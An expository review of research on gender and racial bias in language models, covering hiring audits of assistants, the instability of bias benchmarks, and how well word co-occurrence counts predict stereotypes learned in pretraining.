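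The researchers also report that assistants with a stronger preference for Black candidates tend to have a stronger preference for women, and suggest a common cause in post-training. That pattern also depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. Later models moved away from White and male candidates, but the two preferences are almost unrelated among the 12 later assistants with both results, with a correlation of about −0.07 between the two gaps. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest preference for women and no clear racial preference, while Llama 3.1 8B has the largest preference for Black candidates and only a modest one for women.

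### Favouring women and still sorting them by stereotype

An assistant can choose women more often than men and still steer them towards stereotypically female work. Suppose it fills 100 nursing posts and 100 engineering posts, choosing between an equally qualified man and woman each time. It picks 90 women for nursing and 70 for engineering. Women receive 160 of the 200 posts, but 56 percent of the chosen women are nurses, compared with 25 percent of the chosen men.

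The dissimilarity index measures this kind of sorting:

D = ½ × the sum over occupations of |share of all chosen women in the occupation − share of all chosen men in it|.

It is 0 when the chosen men and women are spread across occupations in the same way and 1 when they never share an occupation. In the example it is ½ × (|0.5625 − 0.25| + |0.4375 − 0.75|), or about 0.31. If engineers earned twice as much as nurses, the women's posts would pay 18 percent less on average than the men's, even though the assistant favors women.

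In Rozado's results, the assistants preferred women in every profession, but more strongly in professions where more of the American workforce is female (r = 0.48). The inheritance argument predicts this correlation from stereotyped text, but it also predicts an overall preference for men.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, tested how gender bias in hiring recommendations affects pay. They gave six small open assistants 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website and had each assistant choose between an equally qualified "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" for every job. To isolate how each assistant sorted men and women across jobs, they then adjusted the probability threshold for counting an answer as a choice of the woman until women received half of its recommendations. The last column of the table compares the pay of jobs for which women and men were recommended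 after this adjustment, using only advertisements that stated a salary.

| Assistant | Women chosen | Women chosen, titles in reverse order | Pay of women's jobs relative to men's, at equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 99.2% | about 48% lower |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 99.5% | about 16% higher |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 79.6% | about 9% lower |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 41.1% | about 9% lower |
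| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.6% | about 13% lower |
| Ministral 8B | 1.4% | 99.9% | about 57% lower |

Gemma chose women most often in the original test but recommended them for much lower-paid jobs. Even before the adjustment, those jobs paid about 20 percent less. Llama 3 also favoured women, but it recommended them for better-paid jobs.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi conclude that most of the models favour men, but three of the six chose women more often, and four did when the order of the titles was reversed. Ministral chose almost no women in one order and almost no men in the other, so its overall preference reflects the order more than gender. Llama 3.1 was the most stable, but it still chose women less often for construction jobs (31 percent) than for jobs in personal care (50 percent). Across broad occupational groups, how often it chose women had a correlation of 0.84 with how often Indian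 employers openly asked for them. This pattern remained when the researchers removed the 2 percent of advertisements that stated a preferred gender.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi repeated the test on Llama 3.1 with a personality described in the prompt. The share of women chosen rose from 41 percent to 95 percent when the prompt described a person very open to new experience, and fell to 11 percent for a disagreeable one, although the model refused to choose in 64 percent of the disagreeable cases. The direction of the bias changed with the prompt, even though it was the same model with the same training each time. The model had learned from its text how different kinds of people might choose, and the prompt affected which of them it imitated.

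### The reply from the inheritance view

All of these results are consistent with base models favouring men and White people. The audits tested post-trained assistants, so they provide little evidence about base models, and developers may have overcorrected the original bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* similarly suggests that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced patterns from its pretraining data and later models did not.

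Arcuschin and colleagues mention overcorrection as a possible explanation for the preference for women but have no direct evidence for it. They say a clean test would need either to compare a base model with its post-trained counterpart or to cover a range of occupations, to see whether the preference holds in stereotypically male jobs as well as female ones. Rozado leaves open whether the preference comes from pretraining, post-training or something else.

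One person's informal test of an older base model supports the inheritance view. In an online forum, a commenter with a background in AI ethics reported that OpenAI's davinci-002 "would always pick the white sounding resume". They also described base models and early assistants such as GPT-3.5 as biased in the traditional direction, and later assistants as often biased the other way. The commenter gave no prompts, names or number of trials, and didn't mention swapping the order of the résumés. Order matters because it alone can make a model choose the same candidate nearly every time, as Ministral's results show.

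The reply preserves the forecast for base models but is incomplete. GPT-3.5-turbo had also been post-trained and favoured White and male candidates, so post-training does not always shift preferences the other way. Newer assistants also learned from newer pretraining text, so their release dates cannot show which stage of training changed the preference. Comparing base models with the assistants made from them can separate the two explanations.

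## The case that bias tests are too unstable to decide

Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it can reveal the source of a bias only if the test measures the same thing in both, and sceptics doubt that existing tests do. They argue that a model's bias is not a single quantity, because a different test or a reworded prompt can change its measured size and even its direction. They also doubt that scores taken from inside a model predict its behaviour in use. Even Resnik, who considers harmful bias unavoidable in language models, notes that an agreed definition of "bias" is hard to find.

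### Tests of the same bias disagree

Some early criticism was about the test sentences. In 2021 Blodgett and colleagues reported unstated assumptions and poor-quality items in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Chen and colleagues give a StereoSet example that begins "She was confident in" and has the model choose between "herself", "himself" and "themselves". A model may pick "herself" because of the word "She" and not because of any stereotype about confidence.

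Two tests can also give opposite impressions of the same model. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, examined five highly rated reward models in detail. A reward model is trained on people's preferences between answers, and it scores an assistant's possible responses so that post-training can steer the assistant towards the high-scoring ones. For the WinoGender test, they compared each model's scores for the "he" and "she" versions of sentences such as "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash." ArmoRM-8B preferred the female version in about 51 percent of 240 pairs, which is close to perfect balance. On StereoSet's gender items, however, it preferred the stereotyped sentence about 67 percent of the time, more than any of the other four models.

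These results conflict only if both scores are meant to measure the same kind of gender bias. The WinoGender score compares "he" with "she" across a balanced set of occupations, so a model that preferred "he" for mechanics and "she" for nurses could score as neutral, while StereoSet would detect that pattern. In a wider group of 16 reward models, 12 clearly preferred gender stereotypes on StereoSet and none preferred the reverse. On WinoGender, six leaned male, four leaned female and six had no clear leaning.

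Averaging across categories can also hide biases. Skywork-8B chose the stereotyped sentence in about 64 percent of StereoSet's gender pairs and 58 percent of its profession pairs, but in 43 percent of its race pairs and 40 percent of its religion pairs. Across all pairs, the figure was 51 percent, close to the neutral 50 percent.

In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on ten assistants. Two tests were nearly useless because the assistants almost always gave neutral answers. The table shows the average results of the other eight. A positive score means the assistants favoured men or followed the stereotype, and a negative score means they favoured women.

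| Test | What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describes an imaginary person | +0.57 |
| WinoBias | Works out whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 |
| OpinionQA | Answers a survey about the workplace | +0.19 |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes/no decisions about people | 0.00 |
| BOLD | Continues a text | −0.04 |
| Reference Letters | Writes a letter of recommendation | −0.04 |
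| Hiring | Chooses between equal candidates | −0.37 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with opposing statements | −0.38 |

The models followed stereotypes when they described people or interpreted pronouns, but favoured women when they had to pick a candidate. The results therefore differ partly because some tests measure stereotyped associations and others measure preferences between candidates. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since Discrim-Eval also involves decisions and showed no overall direction of bias.

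The eight tests did not agree on which models were the most biased. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.07, compared with an average of 0.12 for random rankings. Guey and colleagues then added six weaker models, in case the original ten were too similar to rank. Some individual tests became more reliable, but they still did not agree with one another. The researchers concluded that the tests probably measure different things, but with only nine models scored on every test, they could rule out strong agreement but not weak agreement. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) also found that widely used methods ranked the same models differently.

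### Small changes of wording change the result

*BiAxisBias* (2026) tested eight models on the same statements, using five differently worded questions with the same meaning. In 17.1 percent of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, the model's choice changed at least once. Some of this was randomness, since asking an identical question three times changed 6.3 percent of results, compared with an average of 10.5 percent for three different wordings. Depending on the wording, a model's overall bias score varied by between 5 and 14 percentage points, although the ranking of the models stayed mostly the same.

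Changes that draw attention to gender have a larger effect. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), such changes altered most models' choice of pronoun in roughly half of the cases, often from "he" to "they". The models may have been responding to features typical of a bias test. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) describes models that seemed almost unbiased when asked about one group at a time, but showed severe stereotypes when they had to compare groups. The assistants Rozado tested likewise showed a clear preference for women only when they compared two CVs.

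When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added the instruction "Complete the following sentence" to WinoGender, between 9 and 32 percent of decisions changed, depending on the reward model. Skywork-8B's preference for the male version fell from about 73 percent of pairs to 61 percent. ArmoRM-8B, which had looked neutral without the instruction, preferred the male version in about 59 percent of pairs with it.

The original 95 percent confidence interval for ArmoRM-8B ran from about 45 to 57 percent for the female version, but the result with the instruction was 41 percent, which is outside that range. The interval accounted for chance in the selection of sentences but not for the choice of prompt.

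Ghazaryan and Dönmez scored identical sentences again with a different batch size (the number of inputs the computer processes together). This alone changed 2 to 20 percent of WinoGender decisions, but only 0.2 to 4.3 percent of StereoSet decisions. Researchers call this kind of variation a noise floor. *Lost in Translation* (2026) criticises comparisons of bias between languages for not reporting how much scores differ when the language stays the same.

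### Scores inside a model may not predict its behaviour

Much of the early research measured bias in word embeddings and assumed it would carry over into software built on them. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained embeddings and made the biases in them weaker or stronger. They then used the embeddings in programs that detected hate speech or worked out whom a pronoun referred to, and measured whether the programs made more errors for one group than for another.

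If the assumption were right, a higher score on the Word Embedding Association Test would go with a larger gap in errors. The two correlated moderately in pronoun programs that used word2vec embeddings, but not in those that used fastText embeddings. For hate speech, there was mostly no correlation, and sometimes a negative one.

A mismatch between the tests caused some of this failure. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using words taken from the application tests. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns, but there was still little or no correlation for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a strong correlation between internal scores and behaviour vanished (r² = 0.025) when the internal scores came from a different set of sentences. An internal score may therefore predict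 behaviour well on closely matched material but poorly on other material.

Delobelle and co-workers reached a similar conclusion in a 2022 survey, which Guey and colleagues cite. Measures based on embeddings correlated poorly with one another and with behaviour. The surrounding sentence also affected the scores, which did not match closely even between templates as bland as "There is the ..." and "The ... is there".

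Tests of a model's output can have the same weakness. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared short, artificial tests of gender and occupation with three more realistic tasks in seven instruction-tuned models: writing bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users and exercises for English learners. The least biased model on the artificial tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen one to be the least biased on the realistic tasks. Results on the realistic tasks were also largely unrelated to one another, so none of them could measure a model's bias in general use.

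*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether the status that models associate with Chilean surnames predicts their decisions about people. Eight models were given only a surname and asked to divide 100 points among levels of university prestige and types of secondary school. Seven gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common surnames, by as much as 62 points. The models then scored otherwise identical profiles for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. In five models the effect of an elite surname was practically zero, and the other three showed no consistent advantage.

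Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The study concerned class, not gender or race, and its main prompts specified how much weight to give each kind of evidence, which limited how much a surname could affect the decision. But it adds to the evidence that we cannot tell from a base model's StereoSet score which candidates the model would hire.

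### A neutral result from a base model is hard to interpret

Base models follow instructions poorly, so their answer to "Which candidate is better?" may have little to do with the candidates. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024) found that the models it tested favoured the answer label "A" whatever the question. GPT-2, an early base model from OpenAI, chose "A" almost every time. If researchers labelled the man "A" in half the trials and the woman "A" in the other half, such a model would choose the woman about half the time and appear unbiased, even though its choices depended on the labels.

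Answers that are only partly random cause a subtler error. Suppose a model responds to the candidates in a share a of its decisions, where it chooses the woman with probability p, and picks at random in the rest. The overall share of women chosen is

a × p + (1 − a) × ½ = ½ + a × (p − ½).

Suppose a model chooses women 70 percent of the time when it responds to the candidates, but does so in only a tenth of its decisions and answers at random in the rest. Women then receive 52 percent of the choices. The margin of error for 1,000 decisions is about 3 percentage points, so a study of that size could easily miss the preference. An assistant with the same preference that always responded to the candidates would choose women 70 percent of the time. Researchers comparing the two might conclude that post-training had created a preference, when it had only taught the model to answer the question.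 Random answers shrink the measured preference but do not reverse it, so a consistent direction is still informative.

*Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) uses the term "vacuous neutrality" for small models that look fair because they cannot do the task. Researchers can check for this by comparing how often a model chooses each type of answer with how often that answer is correct. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which introduces Spanish and Catalan versions of the BBQ question set, similarly warns that a low bias score does not mean a smaller model is unbiased. In a hiring test, researchers can check whether the model prefers a clearly better-qualified candidate. Base models respond only weakly to qualifications, so a near-zero gender or racial gap is poor evidence that they are neutral.

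### When a result deserves trust

The sceptics have a good case against ranking similar models by a single bias score, and against predicting hiring decisions from associations alone. Their case is weaker when a bias runs in the same direction across many prompts and models. For example, Chen and colleagues tested five base models from Meta, Mistral AI and Google, and their instruction-tuned versions, using the OccuGender benchmark, which does not require a model to choose between candidates.

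All ten models leaned towards the stereotype, though the strength of the association varied widely. When the prompts asked directly about gender, the models gave male answers 84 to 100 percent of the probability for male-dominated jobs, and female answers 54 to 86 percent for female-dominated jobs. When the prompts only set up a pronoun, the ranges were 73 to 94 percent for male-dominated jobs and 55 to 87 percent for female-dominated jobs.

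A finding about bias in base models deserves similar trust if several tests of the same kind of bias agree on its direction and the finding holds when the wording or the order of the options changes. Tests of associations don't have to agree with tests of candidate preference. The confidence interval should exclude zero and account for variation between both prompts and test items. Any difference between models should also exceed the noise floor, including variation between training runs that differ only in random seed.

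The direction should also be the same across model families, since related models do not provide independent evidence. Three of the five reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied in detail came from Llama 3 or 3.1, and one of them was trained on data derived from another's.

Ranking models requires many more test items than finding a direction. Researchers can estimate a test's reliability, r, by splitting its items in half and checking whether both halves order the models in the same way. To reach a target reliability t, they need to multiply the number of items by

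k = t(1 − r) / (r(1 − t)).

Guey and colleagues estimate that to reach a reliability of 0.8, Marked Personas would need about 248 items instead of 40, and BiasLab about 1,000 instead of 32. These figures are rough because the reliability estimates are uncertain.

Bias tests should count refusals separately from neutral answers. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every gender question in the hiring test, and Guey and colleagues left it out of the hiring results instead of counting it as neutral. The distinction matters when researchers compare a base model with the assistant built from it, because an assistant that refuses to choose may still have a preference.

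## Whether word counts predict a model's associations

If a base model learns its stereotypes from text, someone who has that text should be able to predict them before testing the model. The simplest method is to count which words appear together. These counts predict the direction of most gender associations and give a fair idea of which words have stronger associations. They are much less reliable for predicting the model's associations in a particular sentence.

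### Pointwise mutual information

Raw counts can mislead, because common words appear near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))].

Suppose a corpus has a million sentences, of which 1,000 contain "nurse" and 100,000 contain "she". If the words were unrelated, we would expect about a tenth of the sentences with "nurse", or 100, to also contain "she". If 300 do, that is three times the number expected by chance, so the PMI is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. "He" appears in 200,000 sentences, so we would expect about 200 sentences to contain both "he" and "nurse". If only 100 do, that is half the number expected by chance, so the PMI is −1 bit.

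The gap between the two scores is 2.58 bits, a factor of six, although "she" accompanies "nurse" only three times as often as "he" does. PMI doubles the ratio because "he" is twice as common in the corpus as a whole. In general,

PMI(w, she) − PMI(w, he) = log₂ (sentences with w and "she" / sentences with w and "he") − log₂ (sentences with "she" / sentences with "he").

Subtracting the last term would not help a model predict the next word, since the model lowers its loss by matching the frequencies as they are. Because PMI does subtract that term, a word can have a higher PMI with "she" and still appear more often with "he". If "teacher" appeared in 1,000 sentences, 120 of them with "she" and 180 with "he", its PMI would be 0.26 bits with "she" and −0.15 with "he". A model that matched those proportions would still give "he" the higher probability. PMI is useful for predicting which jobs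 a model will associate with women more than other jobs, but not for predicting which pronoun it will give the higher probability overall.

PMI is also unstable for rare words. A job title found in only ten sentences would have the same score as "nurse" if three of them contained "she", but the score would rise to 2 bits if four did and fall to 1 bit if only two did.

### Comparing the counts with models' preferences

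Yahia and colleagues conjectured that stereotypes are frequent co-occurrences and tested the idea on OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B. Pythia is a family of base models with public training data. The wider study covered more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training.

For each item in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the researchers took the word for the group and the two words that distinguish the stereotyped sentence from its partner. In the sentence about Italy, these are "Italy", "lazy" and "diligent". They counted how often each description appeared within 40 words of "Italy" in a sample of the model's training text, and calculated

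ΔPMI = PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent).

A positive value means that the corpus links Italy more closely with the stereotype. The overall frequency of "Italy" cancels out, but the frequencies of "lazy" and "diligent" do not. The researchers added 1 to every count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, so if neither description ever appeared near "Italy", ΔPMI would depend only on which of the two was rarer in the corpus.

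To control for such effects, they used a partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities are related once others are taken into account. They ranked the items by ΔPMI, by the model's preference for the stereotype, and by each of four control variables: the frequency of the shared words, the sum and the difference of the frequencies of the words that differ, and the difference in sentence length. They then used the control rankings to predict the first two rankings and correlated the errors of those predictions.

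There was no correlation before training. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was positive and statistically significant for both models on both tests. Step 2,000 is about a thousandth of the way through OLMo 2 1B's pretraining. The correlation was also positive for most types of bias taken separately, so no single type produced the overall result.

The paper plots the size of the correlation but does not give the number. With about 2,000 items, even a correlation of 0.05 would be statistically significant, though it would account for only 0.25% of the variation. The test therefore shows that word counts contain some information about a model's preferences, but not that they predict those preferences closely. The true relationship may be stronger than the measured one, because the counts came from a sample of each corpus and sampling errors usually weaken a correlation.

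### Bias appears early in pretraining

Yahia and colleagues found that the bias scores in OLMo 2 1B rose most steeply in the first 130,000 of about 1.9 million pretraining steps (6.8 percent). The table gives the percentage of CrowS-Pairs items in which the model preferred the stereotyped sentence.

| Point in training | All pairs | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1 | 56.9 | 52.6 |
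| Step 130,000 | 58.1 | 63.4 | 58.5 |
| End of pretraining | 59.7 | 64.7 | 59.4 |
| After post-training | 59.7 | 65.6 | 56.3 |

An untrained model has seen no text, so its score of 56.9 on gender cannot reflect a stereotype. It scored 20.7 on the religion pairs. Features of the sentences, such as their length, probably explain both scores. The usual comparison with 50 is therefore misleading here, and the change from the untrained model's score is a better guide to what the model learned. By the end of pretraining, that change is about 8 points for gender and about 7 for race.

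Bias also rose as the model became better at predicting text. Across checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, the CrowS-Pairs score correlated at 0.89 to 0.96 with how well the model predicted the last word of a passage. This is weak evidence for a common cause, because any two quantities that rise quickly and then level off will correlate strongly. The correlation with ΔPMI is better evidence, because it depends on which items the model stereotypes and not only on when it does so.

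An older study suggests that counts also affect how soon an association forms. Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, trained a small language model on about 90 million words of Wikipedia and tracked its gender associations for 54 occupations. The model came to associate both "nurse" and "receptionist" strongly with women, but it did so earlier for "nurse", which appeared 783 times, compared with 66 for "receptionist". "Nurse" also had a higher PMI with female words, so either its frequency or its stronger skew could explain the difference.

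Later training leaves these associations largely in place. Yahia and colleagues examined the internal states of the base and post-trained versions of three small models, from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. They added noise to the model's representation of the group word, which weakened its preference for the stereotype, then restored individual states from an undisturbed run to find which ones brought the preference back. States copied from the post-trained version worked about as well in the base model as its own states did, and vice versa. The strength of the gender preference changed by +8, +2 and −0.4 percent in the three families. An association that word counts help to predict in a base model will therefore usually still be present in the assistant made from it.

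### Same text, different scores

Two models can learn from identical text and still differ in bias. Yahia and colleagues compared ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differed only in random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the training text. They also compared 25 models with a billion parameters each that learned from different mixtures of text. The table shows the lowest and highest scores in each set.

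| Test | Ten seeds, one corpus | 25 corpora |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, gender | 62.7 to 67.5 | 64.3 to 69.8 |
| StereoSet, race | 51.9 to 56.1 | 54.5 to 61.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 56.9 to 61.3 | 55.0 to 66.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 45.3 to 52.0 | 50.8 to 59.1 |

All of these models showed gender-stereotypical bias on both tests, whatever their corpus or seed. The strength of that bias is harder to trace to the text. On StereoSet's gender items, scores had a spread of 5.5 points across models trained on 25 different corpora, and 4.7 points across ten models trained on a single corpus with different seeds. Word counts can't explain the spread between seeds, because those models learned from the same text. The corpus mattered more on the gender items of CrowS-Pairs, where the spread was 11.6 points across corpora and 4.4 across seeds. The comparison is rough because the two sets of models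 differ in size and number.

The 25 corpora included versions of one mixture, Dolma 1.7, with a single source removed. Reddit is an obvious source to suspect of bias, since most of its American users were men, according to figures Bender cites. Removing it moved the gender scores closer to 50 on both tests, but the race score rose on one test and fell on the other. Across all types of bias, the CrowS-Pairs score went from 56.2 to 56.3 and the StereoSet score from 61.0 to 60.4. The researchers used only one model for each corpus in this comparison, so changes this small could come from the random seed alone.

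A much larger change followed when developers kept only a small share of web pages, chosen by a program that rates how educational a page is. The CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.2 to 52.0, although the StereoSet score fell only from 61.9 to 60.0. In another comparison, a model trained on a mixture of three parts of the web corpus DCLM-Baseline to one part of Dolma 1.7 scored 63.5 on StereoSet, higher than a model trained on either alone (61.9 and 61.0). Simple counting would predict a score between those two, because the proportions of words in a mixture lie between those of its parts. The difference is small enough that chance could explain it.

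### Editing the text and retraining

A correlation between counts and bias doesn't prove that the counts cause the bias. Documents in which "nurse" appears near "she" may differ from other documents in many ways, any of which could cause the bias. A stronger test is to change only the pronouns in the text and train the model again.

In 2023, Biderman and co-workers, who created the Pythia models, swapped masculine and feminine pronouns in the training text late in pretraining, and gender bias fell. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tried a more targeted version of this intervention early in the pretraining of OLMo 2 1B and 7B. They used WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." The model has to choose which person the pronoun refers to. Bias is the difference in accuracy between sentences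 whose pronoun fits the job's stereotype and sentences whose pronoun does not.

The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers selected sentence pairs that the model got right with the stereotypical pronoun and wrong with the other one.
2. They went back to an earlier checkpoint and found the documents in the next stretch of training text that mentioned the jobs in those pairs.
3. In documents mentioning stereotypically male jobs they changed male pronouns to female ones. In a separate run they did the opposite for stereotypically female jobs.
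4. They trained the model on the edited stretch, with everything else in its original order, and compared it with a model retrained on the unedited text.

The edits affected between 4.5 and 12.1 percent of the documents in each stretch, but less than 1 percent of the tokens. Bias fell for both groups of jobs in both model sizes. It fell more in the 1B model, which was initially more biased. Because nothing else in the text changed, this is good evidence that the pronouns in a document about a job help cause the model's association with that job. The number of sentence pairs was small, between 18 and 91, but the researchers repeated each run three times to allow for random variation.

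Some bias remained after the edits. Nadkarni and colleagues graph how much remained but give no figures, and they conclude that co-occurrence is not the only cause. The remaining bias is hard to interpret, however, because they edited only a short stretch of text. The 1B model had already trained on 5,500 steps of unedited text before the 500 edited steps, and it may have kept what it learned earlier.

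In a parallel experiment on facts in the same paper, the researchers looked for documents containing both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", in the text a model trained on just before it learned that fact. Replacing these documents lowered the model's accuracy, but it remained 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always guessing the most common answer. When they replaced every document that contained either word, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Documents that contain only one of the two words therefore seem to contribute as well, but the second edit replaced 17 to 44 percent of documents, compared with at most 5 percent in the first.

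### Images and their captions

The closest numerical match between counts and bias comes from models that learn from captioned images. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, studied a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. They used software to find nearly 200 million people in the images and label each person's apparent gender and race. For a word such as "sailor", they took the images that had the word in their captions and showed only men or only women, and calculated the percentage that showed women.

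They compared this percentage with the behaviour of CLIP and Stable Diffusion models. CLIP models learn to match images with captions, and several of them were trained on this collection. The researchers measured whether CLIP rated a word as more similar to pictures of women or of men. Stable Diffusion generates images from text, so they gave it prompts such as "A picture of a sailor" and counted how many of the images showed women.

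With a straight-line fit, the percentages explained 57 to 71 percent of the variation in CLIP's gender bias across 2,261 words for social roles. The figure was highest when the test images came from the collection itself. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, the figures were 64 and 63 percent. Those models had trained on parts of a larger, related collection, so the counts only approximated their training data. Letting the line curve improved the predictions by only one to three percentage points, so the shape of the line matters less than what the counts leave out.

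These figures describe differences between words, so they mean that counts explain much of why a model associates "sailor" with men more than it does "client". They don't mean that 60 or 70 percent of a model's bias comes from its data. The figures also may not carry over to text, because CLIP and Stable Diffusion are not language models. Counting is probably easier with images, because the picture usually shows the person the caption describes. In ordinary text, a "she" within 40 words of "engineer" may refer to someone else.

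The results for race were inconclusive. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to how few captions paired their test words with people who are not White. White people made up about 28 percent of the people detected, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. The software could not assign a race to more than half of the people.

Images whose captions used words related to crime were 51 percent more likely than images in the collection as a whole to show people labelled as Black, and about three times as likely to show people labelled as Middle Eastern. The study did not establish whether the models reproduce these racial skews in proportion.

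English pronouns mark a person's gender in a large proportion of sentences, but writers often leave race unstated or imply it through a name. A count of racial terms will therefore be small and will miss much of the relevant text.

### Sentences with no gendered words

If word counts fully explained gender bias, models would show none on sentences whose words have no link to either gender. Belém and co-workers tested this on 28 language models, and AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (2024) summarises the results. The researchers selected English sentences that work with either a masculine or a feminine pronoun and whose words had almost no correlation with gender in the training data. They then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two versions.

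All 28 models, of any size, showed gender bias on all five sets of such sentences. Most were much more likely to produce "We appreciate that he's here" than the version with "she". They were also more likely to produce the male version of "The flight cancellation affected him", but the female version of "She plans adventurous vacations every year". On two of the five sets, the models were systematically more likely to produce the male sentences.

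Word counts may explain at least some of the male preference. If the correlations corrected for how common each pronoun is, as PMI does, then a neutral sentence is one that leaves the usual proportion of "he" to "she" unchanged. In a corpus where "he" is twice as common, a model that matched the text would favour "he" by two to one in such a sentence. The female preference in the sentence about adventurous vacations is harder to explain, because neither the individual words nor a general surplus of "he" would predict it. The phrase as a whole may belong to a kind of writing in which women appear more often, such as dating profiles or lifestyle articles, and counts of word pairs cannot detect that.

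### General habits and particular words

Models can also learn a general skew and apply it to words whose own counts don't match it. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) looked for this in systems that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. English speakers say "I have become a student" whatever their gender, but an Italian translation has to render "become" as either the masculine "diventato" or the feminine "diventata". The researchers counted both forms of each such word in the systems' training data and found that the masculine form made up about 70 percent of uses on average.

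The system examined most closely produced feminine words that were mostly the rarer form in its training data: 88 percent in Spanish, 86 percent in French and 92 percent in Italian. It was clearly not just choosing the more common form of each word. But it also had access to the speaker's voice, and it was right for 77 to 81 percent of the feminine terms. A system that correctly uses a woman's voice will often produce the rarer form, so these percentages don't cleanly test whether word counts predict its choices.

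Removing the audio provided a better test, because it left only the part of the system that predicts the next word of the translation. In one example, the masculine "diventato" made up 57 percent of that verb's uses in the data, but the system without audio gave it a probability of 85 percent. With the audio, the system gave the feminine form 99 percent. The words already translated may have influenced the 85 percent, but across all the terms the system without audio also favoured masculine forms, somewhat more than the data did. Conti and colleagues conclude that the systems learned a broad preference for masculine forms instead of memorising the proportions for each word. If so, predicting the bias for one word requires knowing about all the others.

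### A stereotype from the background

Sometimes the stereotype comes from a word that has nothing to do with the person, which researchers call semantic leakage. If a user tells a model that a man likes yellow and asks for his job, the model may answer that he drives a school bus. The model may be inferring the man's character from his tastes. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested that explanation by attaching the detail to someone else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still gave answers closer in meaning to "koalas" than they did without the first sentence. In four of them, the effect was stronger than when both sentences were about the same man.

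The researchers then replaced the koalas with 124 subjects that have a gender stereotype, such as cosmetics stores, hunting and nursing. Direct prompts involved the person with the subject, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store", while indirect prompts only placed the subject nearby, as in "Someone walked past a cosmetics store". The models had to give the person's likely gender. For subjects associated with women, the indirect prompts raised the share of female answers to 34.8 percent, from 14.2 percent for a neutral sentence about someone walking down the street. Across all subjects, the indirect prompts had 73 percent of the effect of the direct ones.

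For the four base models among the nine, Chen and colleagues also measured the probability of female and male words immediately after the sentence. They report the results as logarithms. If these are natural logarithms, each version multiplied the odds of the stereotyped gender by roughly the following amounts.

| Base model | Person near the subject | Person involved with the subject |
|---|---|---|
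| Mistral 7B | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6 | 2.0 |

On average, being near the subject multiplied the odds by about 1.9, and being involved with it multiplied them by about 2.2. Involvement therefore affected the models only slightly more than nearness did.

This behaviour resembles what simple counting would produce, because a count of neighbouring words also ignores who did what. It may even predict text accurately. Stories that mention a cosmetics store in the background may be about women more often than other stories are, which would make the store a useful clue to the next pronoun. Either way, a forecast of the model's output based only on the person's job or interests will go wrong if another part of the prompt carries its own stereotype.

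### How far prediction goes for a single word

The captions study has the best available figures for predicting one word at a time. A typical correlation between the counts and the model's bias was 0.80, which means the counts explain 64 percent of the variation. The typical error for an individual word is therefore √(1 − 0.64), or 0.6, times as large as it would be if one predicted the average for every word, a reduction of 40 percent. The counts are better for comparing words. If both quantities follow a bell curve, the counts would put two randomly chosen words in the right order about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

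Part of what they miss comes from indirect association. Girrbach and colleagues point out that a bias can spread between words that often appear together, even if only one of them appears with a gender. Suppose "doula" occurs in 20 sentences of a corpus and none of them has a pronoun. Direct counts then provide no prediction. But if 12 of the sentences also contain "midwife" and 8 contain "hospital", the other sentences with those words may help. Suppose "she" makes up 90 percent of the pronouns near "midwife" and 45 percent of those near "hospital". A rough estimate for "doula" is

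0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.72.

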